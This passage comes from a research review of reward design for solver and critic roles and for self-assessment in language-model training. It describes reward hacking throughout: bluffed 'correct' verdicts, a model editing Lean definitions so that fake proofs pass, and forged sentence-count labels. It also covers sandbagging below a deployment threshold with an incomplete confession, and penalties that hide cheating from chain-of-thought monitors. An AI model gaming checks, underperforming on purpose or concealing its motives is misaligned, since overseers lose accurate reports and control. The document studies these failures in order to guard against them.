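| Same text under swapped role labels | A role label that changes nothing | A change in tone with no change in judgement |
| Disagreement compared with accuracy | A critic that always objects or always agrees | Why the critic fails |
| Internal activations and gradients | A role with no influence, or updates that conflict | Whether the influence is useful |

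*SPIRAL* tested its model against fixed outside opponents. The model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games rose from 18.7 percent before training to 59.5 percent after, so it had learned more than how to beat itself. Self-Disagreement also used outside challengers to check for this. Neither result establishes that the roles are distinct, because better general reasoning could produce both.

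Matches between checkpoints show how much one role has improved only if the other role stays fixed, as in Kenton and colleagues' matches. *SPIRAL* instead played the whole model against its version from 16 steps earlier. The newer version won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games, which does not show how much either role improved.

The most direct test of separation would be to give the trained model the same solution twice, once with the solver's instructions and once with the critic's, and ask for a verdict each time. Identical verdicts across many solutions would mean that the role instructions affect only style. The closest existing experiments, on leniency, changed whether a text was presented to the model as its own or a user's. No study described here has run this test on a solver and critic trained against each other.

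A critic's objections should also depend on whether the solution is right. A simple measure is

$$D = P(\text{objects} \mid \text{wrong solution}) - P(\text{objects} \mid \text{right solution})$$

A critic that objects to 90 percent of wrong solutions and 20 percent of right ones has a $D$ of 0.7. One that objects to everything, or to nothing, has a $D$ of 0. If the critic must always object, as in Self-Disagreement, the test can use its final answer instead. The test must use the same solutions throughout training. Otherwise $D$ may fall because the solver has improved and makes subtler mistakes. Also testing the critic on another model's solutions would help distinguish a failing critic from one that misses the same kinds of mistakes as the solver.

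A classifier could tell the two roles' activations apart just because the roles read different prompts. Zhang and colleagues' attention test avoids this problem by measuring how much one role affects the next, but they used it on cooperating roles. The test would also give a high score to a critic whose bluffs sway the solver.

The gradient measurements in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* offer another approach. They compare each role's gradient $g_k$ with the sum $G$ of all the roles' gradients:

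$$c_k = \frac{g_k \cdot G}{\lVert G \rVert^2}$$

These values add up to 1, and a negative value means that the combined update works against that role. Suppose training adjusts two weights, the solver's gradient is (3, 0) and the critic's is (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), so the solver's value is 1.2 and the critic's is −0.2. Tracking these values during debate training would show whether the combined updates were working against the critic before its objections got worse.

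To isolate the effect of sharing weights, researchers could train a solver and a critic with opposed rewards in three versions: one set of weights, a shared network with an adapter for each role, and two full copies of the network. All three would need the same judge, a separate baseline for each role, and the same number of updates per role. At regular intervals during training, each critic would assess the same right and wrong solutions.

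If $D$ fell with one set of weights but not with two copies, sharing would be the cause, and the version with adapters would show whether a little separation is enough to prevent it. If $D$ fell in all three, the cause would be the reward, the judge or the starting model. If $D$ stayed equally high in all three over repeated runs, one set of weights would be enough to keep the roles apart, at least for that model and task. The runs would have to be long, since the searcher and answer-writer also did better with shared weights at first.

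## Whether rewards for separate parts of a trace can be gamed

Even if the solver and critic stay distinct, they learn only what the reward measures. A designer who wants better arguments can reward the form of an argument, an accurate self-assessment, or only the final answer. A model can earn any of these rewards without doing the reasoning the designer intended.

| What earns the reward | Cheapest behaviour that earns it |
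|---|---|
| The form of an argument | Labelled voices that take turns and agree |
| A true self-assessment | Admitting only the faults that are easy to confirm, or repeating the grader's mistakes |
| The final answer | Reaching it by any route, with any text around it |

### Paying for voices

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* tests whether models keep right answers in a quiz when simulated players contradict them. One of its training methods pays for a debate between voices within one continuous trace:

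$$R = \lambda_{\text{corr}} R_{\text{corr}} + \lambda_{\text{fmt}} R_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda_{\text{iv}} R_{\text{iv}}$$

Here $R_{\text{corr}}$ rewards a right answer, $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards use of the required tags, $R_{\text{iv}}$ is the "inner voice" reward, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The inner voice reward depends on three checks. The first is a pattern search for labels such as "Sceptical voice:". The second turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar embeddings to estimate how many distinct voices there are. The third adds a bonus when an earlier voice returns after another has spoken, which the researchers take as a sign of deeper reconsideration.

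None of these checks asks whether the voices disagree. The following trace is invented for illustration and answers the sum 18 − 6 ÷ 3:

> Curious voice: I wonder which operation comes first. Sceptical voice: Perhaps we should slow down, because haste causes mistakes. Curious voice: Good point, and division does come first. Final consolidation: the answer is 16.

The exchange has the labels, two voices with different wording, and a return to the first voice. But neither voice proposes another answer, and the sceptic's remark would apply to any sum. A model that already had the answer could add this exchange in a few dozen tokens.

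Giving the voices a small weight would not solve the problem. Suppose all four sampled answers to a question are right, and one earns a voice bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433, so the output with the bonus has an advantage of +1.73. A single right answer among four has the same advantage when only correctness is rewarded. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so when the answers in a group are equally good, the model learns only from differences in form.

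The researchers trained five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged equally over the models and four kinds of question.

| Training | Answering alone | With other players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| Debate prompt and reward for voices | 62.2 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary prompt and reward for the answer | 65.6 | 60.8 |

When answering reasoning questions alone, models rewarded for voices were 7.5 points less accurate than models rewarded only for the answer. Both groups lost 7 to 8 percent of their accuracy when other players joined, so the models rewarded for voices were no steadier under pressure. The comparison changes the prompt and the reward together, so it can't show which caused the 7.5-point gap. The paper also prints no traces from the trained models, so readers can't tell whether their voices ever disagreed.

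A designer can instead make the task depend on the format. In *InftyThink+* (2026), a model reasons in rounds, and a program extracts a summary from each round to build the next prompt. If the model breaks the format, the process stops and the model loses the reward for the answer. The researchers therefore left out a separate format reward, which they thought might encourage "superficial template matching". Linked contexts can enforce a format in the same way, because the program needs a readable objection to pass on, but this doesn't ensure that the objection is useful.

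### Paying for an honest confession

OpenAI introduced a method called confessions in late 2025. After answering, the model is asked to write a report that lists the objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. The report is separate from the answer but in the same context. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets additional reward for admitting that it cheated.

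Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept that a model could fool the judge of a confession, but argue that telling the truth is usually an easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt passes 10 percent of the time and a trick passes 50 percent of the time, so the trick earns more reward for the answer. Falsely denying the trick might fool the confession judge half the time, but the model can confess by pointing to the trick, which is easy to confirm. If the judge accepts an honest confession with probability $v$ and a false denial with probability $d$, honesty earns more whenever $v > d$.

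One experiment used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. Yet the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. In one confession, the model reported failing the word-count objective even though it had labelled the sentences.

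A model could game this reward by admitting its obvious faults and leaving out the obscure ones. A judge can easily confirm a fault that the report describes, but may miss one that neither the answer nor the report reveals. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer questions honestly but stay silent about anything nobody thought to ask. A confused model also has no evidence of its mistake to offer, and they found that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved deliberately.

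In their follow-up, training made the model more likely to name its misbehaviour as the reason it had failed an objective. Training had little effect when the model had behaved well. Results got worse on one test in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, although the test was meant to reveal that motive.

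### Paying a model to grade its own proof

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with a reference. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write a proof and then assess it in the same output. Without this training, the model tended to claim that its proof was correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\left[0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m\right]$$

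$s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $s'$ is the model's own score. Each is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The quality of the written assessment, $m$, depends on whether the flaws it describes exist and justify the score. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Quality of the assessment | Reward |
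|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, because the flaws are invented | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |

The factor $m$ closes a loophole that Shao and colleagues found in the verifier's training. They had rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for made-up reasons. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the reasons. When they included the meta-verifier's scores in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

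This factor also discourages the model from reporting doubts it cannot support. Suppose a proof has a 40 percent chance of being right and, if it is wrong, the model has a 50 percent chance of identifying a real flaw. The self-assessment earns an average of 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 if the model claims the proof is right, and 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072 if it reports a fatal flaw. The reward therefore favours claiming the proof is right, even though it is probably wrong.

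A more serious exploit is to write a flawed proof that the verifier accepts and call it correct. This earns the full reward of 1 because the model is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. Shao and colleagues also initialize the proof writer with the verifier's weights, so the two may well miss the same errors.

Human experts nonetheless confirmed the system's best results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, in which the best human scored 90. For these results, the model began with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The evidence that the scores the model gives its own proofs identify the better ones in an ordinary run comes from DeepSeek's own verifier.

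In the last two rounds of training, an automatic process replaced the human graders. It ran several analyses of each proof to look for flaws, then checked whether each reported flaw was real. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof got full marks. Suppose a single analysis has a 10 percent chance of finding a subtle flaw. The chance that at least one finds it rises to 57 percent with eight independent analyses and 99.9 percent with 64. But if the analyses all tend to miss the same flaws, running 64 of them is no better than running one.

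*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) builds on both ideas. It trains a verifier using a meta-verifier's marks as the reward, and accepts a proof only if all eight checks pass. The resulting system beat GPT-5.5 at grading held-out proofs.

### Paying for a verdict that nobody can check

A critic can demonstrate a flaw it finds but has nothing to show when it finds none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this problem by asking models whether Python functions were correct. The model gives its verdict in a single output. If it answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and it earns $r$ if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ without any check.

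On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, an honest attempt pays more on average when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models began with $p = 0.735$, so the reward for a confirmed counterexample had to be more than 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Just below 1, honesty could survive if the model got better at the task quickly enough. In four runs on logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. In four other runs, the reward was a lottery with the same average reward at the start. The lottery did not reward improvement, so the model's attempts did not get better, and honesty collapsed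 in all four runs.

After one type of collapse, the model's verdicts contradicted the truth, but a probe fitted before training could still read the truth from the model's internal activity.

Rewarding the models too much for finding bugs caused the opposite failure. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled correct programs as correct only 45 and 52 percent of the time. The answer "buggy" received no reward on those programs, but training on buggy ones had made it more likely on all programs. A designer therefore can't prevent bluffing just by raising the reward for objections.

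Bottman and Oblomkov got better results by starting with a generous reward for proven answers and lowering it once the model had improved. On harder logic puzzles, honesty stayed at 67 percent or above in three runs. When they used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 percent, and was at most 47 percent by the end.

### Paying only for the final answer

Rewarding the final answer removes the need to judge the argument, but it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For example, a model can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs.

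The mechanical check can also be gamed. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The reward program checked that the code was valid and that the theorem was unchanged, but the model could still edit the definitions around the theorem, and it learned to change them so that fake proofs would pass. In a test on 1,024 problems, 97.9 percent of this model's proofs passed the syntax check. After the researchers fixed the reward and resumed training, 69.8 percent passed, but the model produced more valid proofs.

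Training with a faulty checker can quickly eliminate most of a model's accuracy. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training on 320 responses raised the share of test answers that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

### How rewards change text that nobody scored

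A reward for one part of an output can change another part, an effect called feedback spillover. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this can happen.

Conditional spillover happens because what a model writes in its trace affects what it writes in its answer. Suppose a designer deducts one point whenever an answer mentions a forbidden shortcut, and the answer mentions it 80 percent of the time if the trace does and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Traces that mention the shortcut then score −0.8 on average and the others −0.1, so the deduction trains the model to mention the shortcut less often in its traces but does nothing to stop the model from using it.

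Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so an update that makes a word less likely in the answer may also make it less likely in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training answers to look good to a scoring model could affect the trace in this way. The *Roadmap* cites a case in which penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output also suppressed such mentions in its trace, while the cheating continued. When a solver and a critic share a single trace, a reward for confident answers could likewise suppress the critic's objections.

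Training can also weaken a model's ability to describe its own behaviour. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained models to avoid certain ingredients, then asked them to list their restrictions.

| Training | Compliance with the restrictions | Reporting score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.48 |
| Examples of compliance | 90% | 0.16 |
| Reward for avoiding the ingredients | About 90% | 0.07 |

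The damage was limited to the models' ability to list their restrictions on request. They still had some access to those restrictions, because another form of self-report was more accurate than a probe of their internal activity.

Unscored text can also change unpredictably. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit failure when it could not solve a Countdown problem, then rewarded it only for solving the problems. The attempt and the admission were parts of one continuous output. Across 20 training runs, the model solved between 34 and 49 percent of problems, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The average admission rate was 63 percent, compared with 68 percent before the reward training, and half the runs ended above the starting rate.

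Chance had a large effect on whether the model kept admitting failure. In one test, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from the same saved state, changing only the random sampling. The final rate of admitting failure ranged from 11 to 88 percent. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and some other model families varied much less.

Like admissions of failure, the phrase "Thanks for the question" was unstable, although it has no connection to success or failure. Its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When the researchers taught the model to use it only after a particular marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A critic's objections could be as unstable as the unmarked phrase if neither a reward nor a clear rule governs them.

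Spillover is not always harmful. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that traces can become more informative early in training with verifiable rewards, though the effect depends strongly on the training data.

AI companies have also exposed traces to their reward systems by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of the traces of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found similar errors in several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It saw no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are more difficult to measure.

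Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees with OpenAI, but describes damage that OpenAI's tests could miss. Suppose 0.1 percent of the accidentally graded traces mentioned a dangerous goal, and the grader penalised only those. The model might stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the average results. Accidental grading affected 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training outputs, so the penalty would apply to 15 outputs in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through an arithmetic error. It adds that ordinary spillover from rewards on outputs may matter more than these accidents.

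### Safeguards when there is no answer key

Scoring the answer and the report separately can work without reference answers, as it does in OpenAI's confessions, but the judge must be more likely to confirm an admission than to accept a false denial. Separate scores also stop a model from being penalised for admitting failure. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the reward for the answer discouraged admissions in all 517 groups where this could happen. When they shielded the admission from that reward in three pairs of runs, the rate of admission rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger tests did not show that shielding reliably made the runs more consistent.

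Scoring two parts of a trace separately does not stop the reward for one part from affecting the other, because both scores update the same weights. Dietz and colleagues point out that training a model to confess could therefore harm its ordinary performance. They avoid this by using a separate adapter for reviewing. Once trained, the adapter also needs no answer key, although it still depends on the quality of its training examples.

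Leaving the critic unrewarded works with or without an answer key. Self-Disagreement does this, although it still needs reference answers to reward the ruling. An unrewarded critic can drift as the shared weights change, so developers need to test its objections throughout training.

Another option is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Feng and colleagues applied such a penalty to failed attempts, and the standard deviation in admission rates across runs fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points. Penalising every output made the runs about as consistent and would not require knowing which answers were wrong, but accuracy was 2.4 points lower than when only the failures were penalised. A penalty on the failed reasoning roughly halved the variation, while one on just the final words of the response had no detectable effect. This method preserves whatever honesty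 the model already has, so it can't turn a bad critic into a good one.

Checking against the truth is the strongest safeguard if the check is sound, and some checks need no reference answer. A program can run a counterexample, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. These checks can confirm a specific claim, such as that a bug exists, but usually can't confirm that a critic has found every flaw. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a "reliability cliff" in research on automated agents, where agreement with the truth drops sharply once the reward is no longer mechanically checkable.

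Judges that play no part in setting the reward can reveal some of the gaming that remains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The training judge's scores rose sharply, while those from a separate panel of judges rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger training judge reduced the gap, but the panel still rejected some of the newly rewarded claims throughout training. A widening gap is therefore a useful warning of gaming, even without an answer key. A small gap is weaker evidence that gaming is absent, because the model may have learned to exploit a weakness that all the judges share.
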